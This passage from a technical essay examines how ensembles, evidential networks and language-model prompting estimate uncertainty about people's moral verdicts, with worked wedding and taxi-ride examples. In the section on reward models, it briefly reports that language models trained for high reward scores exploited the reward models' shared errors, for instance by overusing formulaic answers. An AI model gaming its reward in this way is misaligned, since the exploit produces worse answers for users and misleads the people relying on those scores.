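The usual interpretation assumes that members agree where training data are plentiful and differ where data are sparse. Suppose 2,000 training stories resemble the wedding, and half of their verdicts are "wrong". Training then pushes every member towards 0.5, whatever its seed. For a story unlike anything in the data, the members' predictions spread out because they depend on each member's random initial weights.

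An ensemble can only detect uncertainty about things that vary between its members. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, separate uncertainty that comes from the training procedure, including the seed, from uncertainty that comes from which dataset happened to be drawn. If unusually harsh voters happened to judge most of the stories about weddings, members that differ only in their seeds would all learn the same harshness. Training each member on a different random sample of the verdicts would reveal some of this uncertainty.

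### Agreement on the wrong answer

Even members trained on different samples can make the same error. Suppose the training data include nothing about the taxi ride but many stories about accepting free things, and readers condemned half of those stories. If all five members treat the taxi ride like one of these stories, they might predict 0.48, 0.51, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.49. The members agree despite having no data about the taxi ride, and their output is the same as it would be for the wedding.

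The members' average squared error shows how much such an ensemble misses. If q̄ is the members' average prediction and p* the true share, then

average squared error = (q̄ − p*)² + variance of the members' predictions.

For the taxi ride, with a true share of 0.96, this is 0.2116 + 0.0002. Disagreement between members measures only the 0.0002, less than a thousandth of the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive a similar split for logarithmic loss and call the two parts *visible* and *invisible*. Adding more members of the same kind doesn't reduce the invisible part.

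The predictions can't reveal the mistake. With only one verdict per case, the data look the same in the divided and unanimous worlds of the previous section, so the ensemble members settle near 0.5 in both.

Jiménez and colleagues point out that a shared error also inflates the aleatoric estimate. For the taxi ride, the members' average entropy is 0.999 bits, while the true distribution's is 0.24. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the effect with an ensemble that predicts one number from another. Over part of the range, the true curve bends sharply and the data contain almost no noise. Regularisation, which makes a network less likely to fit complicated patterns, kept the members from following the bends. The ensemble estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty there, although the reverse was true.

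Johnson and colleagues ran a similar test with two possible outcomes. They drew the input x from a bell curve centred on 0, and the probability of a positive outcome rose and fell as x changed, rapidly near 0 and slowly farther out. Data were therefore most plentiful where the probability was hardest to fit. From their formula, the probability near 0 swings between about 0.4 and 0.99 and back each time x moves by 0.05. The training set had 25,000 values of x with two outcomes each, so roughly 500 values fell in each of those swings.

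An ensemble of eight networks failed to match the true probabilities near x = 0 but gave low uncertainty there. A Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian method that makes assumptions about how smooth the curve is, failed in the same way. An evidential network, which predicts its own uncertainty directly, gave high uncertainty around x = 2, where it fitted well. Only the model trained to predict pairs of outcomes gave an uncertainty that followed its actual squared error. All four methods were close to first-order calibrated, so an ordinary calibration check would have missed these failures.

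The comparison favours pairs somewhat more than a neutral one would. Johnson and colleagues say they chose the Gaussian process's smoothness setting to emphasise the failure, and that a standard method for comparing settings might have found a better one. The pair model was also overconfident beyond x = 3, where there were hardly any data. Johnson and colleagues suggest combining it with a method that handles unfamiliar inputs better. A second test with a randomly chosen curve gave similar results.

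Moral verdicts probably have many such sharp swings between similar stories.

### Smaller disagreements in larger models

Kirsch argues that disagreement between members can also vanish as models grow. He starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If individual networks' predictions have variance V, averages of M independent networks have variance V/M. In the bottom row of the table above, V is about 0.18. If each member were instead the average of 100 such networks, the variance between members would be about 0.0018. The averaging would add no information about the case, but the members would agree almost perfectly.

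Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide neural network does something similar internally, averaging over many units that act like small models. In one experiment, he trained ensembles of ten networks to read handwritten digits. Wider networks disagreed less with each other, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while their accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network, and these disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks did. He notes that this fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. His experiments used small networks and image classifiers, not language models.

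Disagreement can shrink in this way and still rank cases correctly. In the digit experiment, the wider ensembles had lower disagreement scores but were slightly better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A fixed cutoff is less reliable than a ranking, because if a developer treats any score above 0.1 bits as ignorance, a larger model may never reach that cutoff.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the trend in language models predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in recent web text, using 72 comparisons between public models of similar size. According to their fitted curves, making the models ten times larger cuts the disagreement by between 24% and 37% and the invisible error by between 42% and 53%. Disagreement therefore shrinks but accounts for a growing share of the remaining error. This makes Kirsch's collapse look less alarming for language models, although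 the size of the invisible part depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach. The result also may not carry over from web text to moral verdicts, where a handful of missing customs could matter a great deal.

### Many members, one base model

The members of a large ensemble often share most of their training. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, observe that keeping even five large language models in memory is impossible in many settings. They train several *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to one large model that stays fixed, and find that ensembles of these improve both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) used ensembles of five adapters, all on the same model, Mistral-7B. But every member inherits the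 gaps in the base model. If neither the base model's training text nor the training verdicts cover taarof, no adapter will supply that knowledge.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much diversity is lost when models share part of their training. They trained small language models partway, then continued training several copies separately. Copies separated halfway through disagree about 63% less than independently trained models, and by extrapolation, copies separated with a tenth of the training left disagree about 82% less. Pairs of adapters disagreed two to four times less than pairs of full copies made at the same point, about five-eighths of the way through. Combining this with their formula gives adapters roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models.

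The closest evidence on human judgments concerns *reward models*, which score a language model's replies by how much people would prefer them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of a language model and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when used to pick the best of 16 replies, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different replies more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Those that shared a pretraining run agreed more. Reward models from separate pretraining runs still shared some errors, and language models trained for high scores exploited them, for instance by overusing formulaic answers.

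Forcing ensemble members to differ is not much of a solution. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) gave adapters more varied starting weights in a test on medical images, and calibration improved at first and then got worse. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalised members for agreeing, disagreement rose, but mostly because individual members became less accurate.

### Models from different companies

Models trained separately by different companies should share fewer blind spots. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, using five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They wanted to catch confident errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time and so appears certain.

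Their method scores how similar two answers are in meaning. The aleatoric score is one minus the average similarity between a model's own answers. The total score is one minus the average similarity between that model's answers and those of all five models, and the epistemic score is the total minus the aleatoric score. They compared the total, based on two answers from each of the five models, with the aleatoric score based on ten answers from one model. The ten tasks included trivia, translation, summaries and arithmetic problems, and another language model judged which answers were correct.

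The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Including the other models raised this chance on average in every task, by up to 0.15 on questions that require combining several documents. In a separate test on short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which have since been superseded. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, the wrong ones still had higher epistemic scores than the right ones.

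The method worked best where a question had a single correct answer. In the summarising task, models often wrote different but equally valid summaries, so disagreement was a poor guide to error. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models with similar training data may make the same mistakes and so appear more certain than they should. None of their tasks involved moral questions. Their aleatoric score measures how much one model's answers vary, not how much people disagree, so a model that always calls the friend's silence "not wrong" would score zero on the wedding case.

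Anyone who applies the method to verdicts should also change how it compares models. Suppose that each answer is either "wrong" or "not wrong", and that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the model under test says "wrong" with probability q and another model does so with probability r, the epistemic part of their comparison works out as

(r − q)(1 − 2q).

This is zero whenever q is 0.5, whatever the other model predicts. A model that gives the taxi ride 0.5 would therefore get an epistemic score of zero even if the other four all gave the ride 0.96. Testing each model in turn and averaging the results fixes this, and the average is twice the variance of the models' predictions.

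### When the members' populations disagree

Unlike in the cases so far, ensemble members can disagree about moral verdicts without any of them being wrong. Suppose people again divide by age over the groom's friend, and a developer trains half the members on verdicts from the over-fifties and half on verdicts from younger people. If every member learns its own population perfectly, the predictions are 0.95 and 0.05, with an average of 0.5. If the two groups are the same size, that average matches the overall verdict distribution exactly, even though the members' disagreement of 0.71 bits looks like severe ignorance.

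A developer can also build such an ensemble by accident. Hamidieh and colleagues say ensembles gain useful variety from differences in how companies train their models to behave. That makes sense for trivia, but on a moral question two models may differ because their makers trained them towards different norms. With only one model from each company, nobody can tell such a difference from one caused by ignorance.

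To solve this, the developer trains several members on each population, varying only their random seeds and the data sampled from that population. Kirsch shows that the total disagreement in a grouped ensemble is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the average disagreement within them. To find the disagreement between groups, the developer averages each group's predictions and calculates how much these averages disagree. The table shows this calculation for three invented ensembles of four members, each with an average prediction of 0.5.

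| What the members have learned | Trained on over-fifties | Trained on younger people | Within populations, in bits | Between populations, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two populations disagree | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Little about either population | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Each population is evenly split | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Without the grouping, the top two rows would be identical.

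How to count the disagreement between populations depends on whose verdicts the developer wants to predict. If only the over-fifties matter, the developer should leave out the members trained on younger people. If the target is all adults, the 0.71 bits of disagreement are part of the spread in verdicts. Adding them to the members' average entropy of 0.29 bits gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, which is correct for an even split.

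Real ensembles are noisier than the table. If predictions have variance V across seeds, the average of K members still has variance V/K, so two identical populations will appear to differ slightly. One check is to shuffle the judges between the two groups, train the ensemble again, and see how much disagreement between groups remains. The two groups should also judge the same stories, in the same wording and in similar numbers. Otherwise a difference between a paid survey and an online forum could be mistaken for a difference between generations.

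A simpler design trains every member on verdicts from both populations, with the judge's age group as an input. Each member then predicts a share for each group, and the developer averages the two, weighted by group size, before comparing members. If the members have learned that the generations disagree, each member's average is 0.5 and the members no longer differ.

Two populations may give different verdicts without disagreeing morally. Members trained on verdicts from Toronto might predict 0.04 for the taxi ride while members trained on verdicts from Tehran predict 0.96, only because few readers in Toronto have heard of taarof. The difference is evidence of moral indeterminacy only if it persists after readers in both cities have learned about the custom and judged the same act. Members trained on one population can also make the same errors about it, so the developer needs held-out pairs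 of verdicts from each population to measure how far the members' predictions are from the true shares.

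## Evidential networks that predict their own evidence

An *evidential network* outputs a curve over the possible shares from a single model in a single pass, whereas an ensemble needs several trained models to produce one. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposed the design so that a network trained on handwritten digits could output "I do not know" for a picture of a cat.

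### From evidence to a curve

An ordinary verdict model converts its final number into a probability. An evidential network instead outputs two non-negative numbers, e_w for "wrong" and e_n for "not wrong". Sensoy and colleagues call them *evidence*, meaning the support the network finds in the input for each answer. In a digit image, for example, a large circle may add evidence for a zero.

Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters of a Beta distribution, so the curve is Beta(e_w + 1, e_n + 1). With three or more verdicts, the same recipe gives a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to several shares. If S = e_w + e_n + 2, the verdict probability is the mean of the curve,

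q = (e_w + 1)/S.

Two further quantities come from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with incomplete evidence. *Vacuity*, the lack of evidence, equals 2/S with two verdicts, so it is 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The rest of the total goes to the two verdicts as *belief masses*, b_w = e_w/S and b_n = e_n/S. *Dissonance* measures how far these masses conflict:

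dissonance = (b_w + b_n) × (1 − |b_w − b_n| / (b_w + b_n)).

This simplifies to twice the smaller mass. When both masses are zero, the formula is undefined, and *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) sets dissonance to zero.

| Evidence for "wrong" and "not wrong" | Verdict probability | Vacuity | Dissonance | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 40) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Contested |
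| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | Unknown |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Little evidence, and it conflicts |
| (77, 3) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.07 | Widely condemned |

The method is appealing because it can distinguish the cases in the top two rows. Both give a verdict probability of 0.5, but (40, 40) gives a narrow peak with a standard deviation of 0.055, and (0, 0) gives the flat curve. An ideal evidential network would output something like the top row for the groom's friend. If its training data had never covered taarof, it would output something like the second row for the taxi ride. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) draws almost the same contrast and recommends vacuity for separating unfamiliar texts from texts that lie between two categories. The third row is an example of conflict and lack of evidence occurring together, which *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using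 Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* (2019) notes can happen.

### The original loss on a divided case

Whether a network ever produces these outputs depends on the loss that trains it. Sensoy and colleagues average the squared error over the whole curve. When a judge says "wrong", this comes to

2(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)/(S + 1).

The left-hand term is the error of the verdict probability. The right-hand term comes from the curve's variance and shrinks as evidence accumulates.

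They then add a penalty, because otherwise the network may produce evidence for answers that are wrong. The program deletes the evidence for the verdict the judge gave and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the remaining curve from a flat one. For a judge who says "wrong", the penalty is

ln(1 + e_n) − e_n/(1 + e_n).

The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data and then stays at 1, so the network can explore before the full penalty applies.

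This works as intended for digits, where nearly every image has one right label. But readers' moral verdicts on the groom's friend divide evenly, so evidence for either verdict incurs the penalty half the time. An output of (40, 40) has an average loss of 3.24, with 0.51 from the error and variance terms and 2.74 from the penalty, while an output of (0, 0) has a loss of 0.67. The loss is lowest at about 0.12 units of evidence for each verdict, and more verdicts would not change that.

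Vacuity at that minimum is 0.89, so the network marks the wedding as almost unknown even after unlimited verdicts on it. For the taxi ride, with unlimited verdicts from people who grew up in Iran, the same loss gives about 9 units of evidence for "wrong", none for "not wrong", and a vacuity of 0.17. Because both cases have unlimited data, the difference in vacuity reflects only how divided the judges are. Sensoy and colleagues wanted total evidence to shrink to zero for an example that the network cannot classify correctly. Nobody can reliably guess one reader's verdict on the wedding, so the design treats a contested case as unknown.

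### What sets the width

Other evidential networks use different losses, some of which can produce (40, 40). Several papers have examined whether any of these losses trains a network to estimate its epistemic uncertainty accurately.

One kind of loss, like the one above, averages the error over all the shares in the curve. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show that, for squared error and cross-entropy, spreading predictions around a mean never gives a lower average error than predicting the mean itself. Without a penalty, the loss therefore falls as the curve narrows and is lowest when the curve is a single point, however much data there is. After ten verdicts on one case, five each way, the network minimizes this loss by outputting unlimited evidence on both sides.

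Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) observed this experimentally in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They trained networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, with up to 15,000 passes through the data. The parameters of the curves were still growing when training ended.

Some methods instead compare only the curve's mean with the verdict. The outputs (40, 40) and (0, 0) then have the same loss, because both have a mean of 0.5. The data therefore don't determine the total evidence, which is another form of the earlier argument about one verdict per case. Jürgens and colleagues found that networks that differed only in their initial weights ended up with very different amounts of total evidence.

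A penalty on narrow curves prevents both problems, but the penalty's weight then determines the curve's width. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) shows that several published losses with different motivations are mathematically equivalent. Apart from the extra training examples that some methods use to represent unfamiliar inputs, each loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the curve plus λ times the curve's divergence from a flat one. For a case with a true share p, the best curve can be found as follows.

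1. If the network predicts a share P, its average cross-entropy is −p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P).
2. The curve that best balances an average cost against the penalty has a height proportional to exp(−cost/λ).
3. Putting the cross-entropy into that formula gives a height proportional to P^(p/λ) (1 − P)^((1 − p)/λ).
4. This is a Beta distribution with p/λ units of evidence for "wrong" and (1 − p)/λ for "not wrong".

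The total evidence is 1/λ for every case in the training data. If the developer sets λ to 1/80, the network should output (40, 40) for the wedding and (76.8, 3.2) for a taxi ride on which it has plenty of data. Setting λ to 1/800 would multiply all of these numbers by ten, even with no new verdicts.

The next table shows how far this is from counting by comparing the network's best output with ordinary Bayesian updating from a flat curve, for one case on which exactly half of the judges say "wrong".

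| Verdicts on the case | Bayesian evidence | Network, λ = 1/80 | Network, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 1) | (40, 40) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 80 | (40, 40) | (40, 40) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 10,000 | (5,000, 5,000) | (40, 40) | (0.5, 0.5) |

A Bayesian applies the flat starting curve once, and its influence fades as verdicts arrive. The evidential loss applies the penalty again with every verdict, so the penalty grows as fast as the data. Setting λ to 1/n would reproduce the Bayesian answer for a case with n verdicts, but the same λ applies to the whole training set. Bengs and colleagues consider making λ smaller as the data grow and point out that the uncertainty would still be controlled externally.

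They also simulated repeated tosses of a fair coin, using squared error. With a weight of 0.00001, the curve had collapsed to a point after ten tosses. With a weight of 1, it narrowed at about the rate of a Bayesian estimate, with its entropy falling from 9.6 bits after ten tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000 (a flat curve has just under 10). These figures are consistent with a loss that counts the penalty once for the whole dataset rather than once per toss, so the simulation is not evidence about the version in the table. The result for that version rests on the algebra.

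Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential networks with an explicit reference. They invented a problem in which the chance of a positive outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then falls back as the input changes. They drew 100 training sets from it, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the 100 predictions as the reference. An accurate evidential network trained on just one of these sets should report about the same spread.

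None did, whether the sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. Without a penalty, networks that averaged the error over the curve reported almost no uncertainty. Adding a penalty widened their curves, but the widths still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs outside the range of the training data. Other penalty weights between 0 and 0.5 made little difference to this.

Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget, because λ fixes the total epistemic uncertainty that the network spreads over its training examples. They conclude that the scores have no quantitative meaning and can only rank cases. Their theorem is weaker than the experiments, since it proves only that some penalty weight gives a wrong curve for some input. The reference is also limited, because ordinary networks trained on different samples can share an error, as the members of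 an ensemble do, and their spread would not reflect it.

### Scoring a curve against one verdict

This may only mean that researchers have not yet found the right loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether one could exist. For ordinary probabilities, cross-entropy is such a loss. A forecaster who believes that 70% of judges will say "wrong" minimizes her expected cross-entropy only by reporting 0.7. Statisticians call a loss with this property *strictly proper*. With a strictly proper loss for curves, a forecaster would minimize her expected loss only by reporting the curve she believes.

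With one verdict per case, no such loss is possible. Suppose a loss assigns the penalty L(Q, wrong) to a reported curve Q if the judge says "wrong", and L(Q, not wrong) otherwise. A forecaster whose own curve has the mean q expects to pay

q L(Q, wrong) + (1 − q) L(Q, not wrong).

This formula uses only the mean of her curve. A forecaster who is sure that people split evenly over the groom's friend has q = 0.5, and so does one who has no idea how they split. They therefore expect the same loss from any report, and the same report is best for both. If that report is a narrow peak, the ignorant forecaster does best by pretending to be sure.

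The formal theorem in the 2023 paper goes further and excludes some losses that are merely *proper*, meaning that no report beats an honest one but others may tie with it. Part of this is too strong, because squared error on the curve's mean satisfies one of the theorem's sets of conditions and is still proper. An honest report always has the right mean, although this loss does not reward the right width.

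Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to missing data at the level of shares. The loss compares a predicted distribution over shares with a single verdict, when the natural comparison would be with shares. They say that such data cannot exist even in principle, because each case has only one true share. They conclude that learning a distribution over shares has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which then affects the model's uncertainty estimates.

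That is right about a single case. But the impossibility argument depends on scoring each curve against one verdict, and using pairs of verdicts partly avoids the problem for groups of cases.

### Ranking cases and declaring a prior

Evidential networks have often done well in practice, mostly at detecting inputs unlike their training data. Sensoy and colleagues demonstrated this by gradually rotating an image of the digit 1. An ordinary network confidently classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

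This success is compatible with the criticisms. A system can detect unfamiliar inputs if it gives them higher scores than familiar ones, and that order does not change if λ multiplies every score by about the same factor. Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks are best understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that they succeed at this despite measuring uncertainty poorly.

Ordinary training doesn't constrain the network's output on inputs that never appear in it, so even the ranking needs some support from the design. Some methods train the network to output a flat curve on a separate set of unfamiliar examples. Others, such as the *posterior network*, estimate how densely the training examples cluster around the new input and multiply that density by the number of examples with each label. Evidence then decreases by construction as inputs get farther from the training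 data.

Moral verdicts are a harder test of the ranking than digits. Few digit images are ambiguous, so high vacuity usually means that an image is strange. With the original loss, the wedding also gets high vacuity, so a developer who sends the highest-vacuity cases to annotators would collect many verdicts on cases that divide people. A network can also make the opposite mistake and give the taxi ride low vacuity because it groups the ride with familiar stories about free things.

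The other defence accepts that λ is a choice. Every Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, and stating the prior lets readers judge the result. A developer could likewise report that λ was 1/80, that this gives about 80 units of evidence to any familiar story, and that the figure is useful only for comparing familiar stories with unfamiliar ones. I think this is reasonable, but the analogy with a prior is imperfect because more data eventually outweigh an ordinary prior but not λ.

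Shen and colleagues suggest a repair that takes more computation. They train several models on random resamples of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of the models' predictions. This gives the width a source other than λ, and they report better results than existing evidential methods on standard tests. However, the network can learn any mistake that all the models share.

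A developer could correct an evidential network's output afterwards, using the pair-based method of Ciosek and colleagues (2026). Hoarau's criterion (2026) would help less, because a network with the right verdict probabilities could satisfy it whatever amount of evidence it predicted.

### Evidence is not a count of verdicts

With the loss that Shen and colleagues analyse, the 80 units in an output of "40 units of evidence each way" are equal to 1/λ. Such an output can be mistaken for a count of 40 people who condemned the act and 40 who excused it, even though the network may have been trained on eight verdicts per story and none on this one.

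The conflict may also come from patterns in other stories rather than from disagreement among people. The taxi story contains an unpaid fare, which went with "wrong" in other stories, and an offer to ride for free, which went with "not wrong". A network could add 40 units of evidence from each pattern and output a dissonance of 0.98, although 96% of people who grew up in Iran would condemn the passenger.

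The verdict model of Lourie and colleagues comes closer to making the numbers meaningful. In one version, they replaced the usual final step with one that outputs two or more positive numbers, used directly as Dirichlet parameters. They trained it on the full vote counts for each anecdote, with a loss based on the probability that the Dirichlet distribution gives those counts. When an anecdote has several votes, a narrow distribution and a flat one give the counts different probabilities, so training can favour one width over the other.

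The change improved predictions slightly. The cross-entropy of the language model RoBERTa fell from 1.046 to 1.030 on the anecdotes and from 0.577 to 0.566 on the pairs of actions. But on a separate set of cases, this method and an ordinary output trained on the vote shares both scored 1.027 on the anecdotes and 0.570 on the pairs. The improvement evidently came from using all the votes instead of the majority verdict. These scores depend only on the average prediction, so they do not show whether the widths were right.

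Even with a perfect fit, the curve would describe how the true shares vary among stories that the network treats alike, so its parameters would not be vote counts for any one story. If those shares all lie close to 0.5, the parameters should be large, even if each story had only five votes.

A developer who wants to treat the evidence as a count of verdicts would have to check several things.

- **The weight.** Retrain the network with half the λ. If the evidence roughly doubles, it reflects a setting and not the data.
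- **The amount of data.** Train on a tenth of the verdicts, then on all of them. A real count should grow about tenfold, while the verdict probabilities stay roughly the same.
- **The relevant verdicts.** Add 100 new verdicts on the taxi ride and retrain. Evidence for that story should rise by about 100, and evidence for unrelated stories should hardly change.
- **Independence.** If forum users copied earlier votes, the count should be lower than the number of votes.
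- **Accuracy.** Compare the curves with several held-out verdicts per case, because a network could pass the other checks and still be wrong about how people judge.

I expect most evidential networks to fail the first two. The posterior network is the most likely to pass the second, because its formula includes the number of training examples. But its density term depends on how the network scales its internal features, so the result is not a count of similar stories, let alone of people.

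## Language models asked for moral verdicts

Lourie and colleagues could train a model on vote counts because they had collected the votes. Many developers have no verdicts to train on, so they ask a general-purpose language model about the case. These models generate text one token at a time. Developers can get a 0.5 from such a model in three ways, and it means something different in each.

### Three sources of a 0.5

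Suppose a developer gives a language model the wedding story and asks it to reply "A" if the friend's silence was wrong and "B" if it was not. The model assigns a probability to every token that could begin its reply. If "A" gets 0.30, "B" gets 0.30 and other openings such as "It" share the remaining 0.40, the developer drops the other openings, rescales the two remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and records a *token probability* of 0.5 for "A".

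The developer could instead run the prompt 20 times, with the program picking each token at random according to its probability, and record the share of runs that end in "A". If the model answers immediately, this share is only a noisy estimate of the token probability. The share also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program picks. At a temperature of 0.5, a token probability of 0.6 becomes 0.69, and at a temperature near zero the program almost always picks the more likely letter.

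The two numbers can differ much more if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes the letter. The token probability of the chosen letter might be 0.98 in every run, even though half the runs end in "A" and half in "B".

The developer can also ask the model to write a percentage, whose meaning depends on the question. The answer to "How confident are you that he acted wrongly?" is something like a credence, while the answer to "What share of American adults would say he acted wrongly?" is an estimate of the verdict distribution. A model could reasonably answer 50% to the first question and 80% to the second.

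None of these numbers is by itself an estimate of the verdict distribution, p\*(x). A token probability describes how the text is likely to continue, given the model's training. People who write about weddings online are not a representative sample of adults, and later training shifts the probabilities again, towards replies that raters prefer. Sampling 1,000 answers instead of 20 measures the model's answer distribution more precisely, but the answers still come from one model, not 1,000 people. A stated percentage can at least be about people, if the prompt asks for that, but it is still generated text, and ordinary training does not tie it to a survey.

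Researchers usually test these numbers by how well they match the correctness of the model's answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this standard to compare token probabilities, stated numbers and verbal expressions of confidence across 80 language models. A model could do well on that test and still predict poorly how people divide over the wedding, for which no answer key exists.

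Asking a model for a range of probabilities could, in principle, separate moral indeterminacy from model ignorance. A model that can predict how people divide over the groom's friend could write "between 45% and 55%", and one whose training data didn't cover taarof could write "anywhere from 0% to 100%" for the taxi ride. But the model generates the range as text too, so a developer would have to check against human verdicts that wide ranges go with large errors. The prompt also has to specify that the range is about people's verdicts, not about whether the act was wrong.

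How the developer obtains the number also affects which failures it can reveal. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports two opposite failures. When a question has several correct answers, a model's correct responses look uncertain. When a question is underspecified, the model may commit to one arbitrary reading, so that token probabilities and repeated answers both look confident. For example, if the taxi story leaves out the city, a model might assume Toronto and answer "not wrong" in all 20 runs. In some of the models the paper tested, stated confidence detected underspecification better. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) argues more generally that what a method can recover depends on where in the model's computation it reads its signal.

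### Spelling out the question

When an unclear question might distort the answer, one remedy is to spell out the question's possible readings. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step method for doing this, using the example "Who is the president of this country?"

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "This country refers to the US".
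2. The program adds each clarification to the question separately and records the model's predicted answers.
3. It averages the predictions.
4. It splits the entropy of the average into the disagreement between clarifications and the average entropy that remains under each one.

In symbols, where Y is the answer, C the clarification and x the question,

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)].

This is the formula for an ensemble of models, with clarifications in place of models and the interpretation reversed. Disagreement between ensemble members counts as epistemic uncertainty, but disagreement between clarifications counts as aleatoric because it comes from the question, not the model. The remaining entropy counts as epistemic, on the assumption that an unclear question is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. Hou and colleagues concede that this departs from the usual definition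 of epistemic uncertainty, and they focus on the ambiguity term.

When they built an ensemble by giving ChatGPT different sets of worked examples, its aleatoric scores for ambiguous and unambiguous questions were almost the same, so they had reason to try a different method.

For moral verdicts, the assumption about the only source of aleatoric uncertainty is the weak point, as three invented cases show.

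| Case | Probability of "wrong" under two clarifications | Disagreement, in bits | Remaining entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride, city left out, model knows about taarof | 0.04 (Toronto), 0.96 (Tehran) | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Taxi ride in Tehran, model has never met taarof | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Wedding, whole story told | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

The method handles the top row well, where the story is missing a fact that decides the verdict and the system should ask for it. But it can't tell the other two rows apart. Once the wedding story is complete, there is nothing left to clarify, so the method attributes the entire split to model ignorance, even if the model has learned exactly how people divide.

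A developer could change the bottom row by allowing clarifications about values. If one clarification puts loyalty to the groom first and another puts the bride's confidence first, the predictions might be 0.95 and 0.05. The disagreement would then be 0.71 bits, and the method would classify the question as highly ambiguous. So the score depends on whether a moral principle counts as a clarification.

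### Counting interpretations instead of answers

Another problem is that the answers under each clarification depend on what the model knows. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure ambiguity without using the answers at all. They prove three simple results about what answers add.

If each interpretation of a question leads to a different single answer, the spread of answers equals the spread of interpretations, so collecting answers is redundant. If the model gives the same predictions under every interpretation, the answer-based score is zero however ambiguous the question is. If a question has only one interpretation but the model's answer changes with the wording of a clarification, the score is positive when it should be zero.

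The taxi example, which leaves out the city, shows how a false zero can arise. A model that has not learned about taarof may predict "not wrong" for both Toronto and Tehran. Because its answers don't vary, clarification ensembling detects no ambiguity, even though most people's verdict would depend on the city. Nahum and colleagues call this *epistemic leakage* because the model's ignorance leaks into a score meant to describe the question.

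Their alternative asks a model for clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. If five of ten clarifications set the ride in Iran and five in Canada, the score is 1 bit, regardless of how the model would then answer. Because some interpretations are much more likely than others, a language model can optionally estimate how plausible each one is.

They tested the score on ambiguous trivia questions, questions about pictures, and requests to search a database. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous item scores higher than a random unambiguous one, which is 50% for guessing. Their best method averaged 63.34%, compared with 60.85% for the best method that used answers. Although 63% is still closer to guessing than to reliable detection, the new method generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens, and its scores were less correlated with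 epistemic uncertainty.

Leakage can also enter earlier, because a model that doesn't know that the city matters may never suggest it as a clarification. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares this weakness with the answer-based ones. They also set aside fully specified questions that have several valid answers. The full wedding story resembles such a question. It has one interpretation, so it scores zero, as does a taxi ride clearly set in Tehran. A developer can therefore use the method to find out that a story needs more detail, but not to distinguish disagreement from ignorance once the story is complete.

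### Verdicts that change with the wording

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) use rewording in the opposite way. They generate five paraphrases of a question, collect one answer to each, and treat variation between the answers as a sign that the question is ambiguous. They measure knowledge gaps by the disagreement among five adapters trained on one base model, and randomness by repeated sampling.

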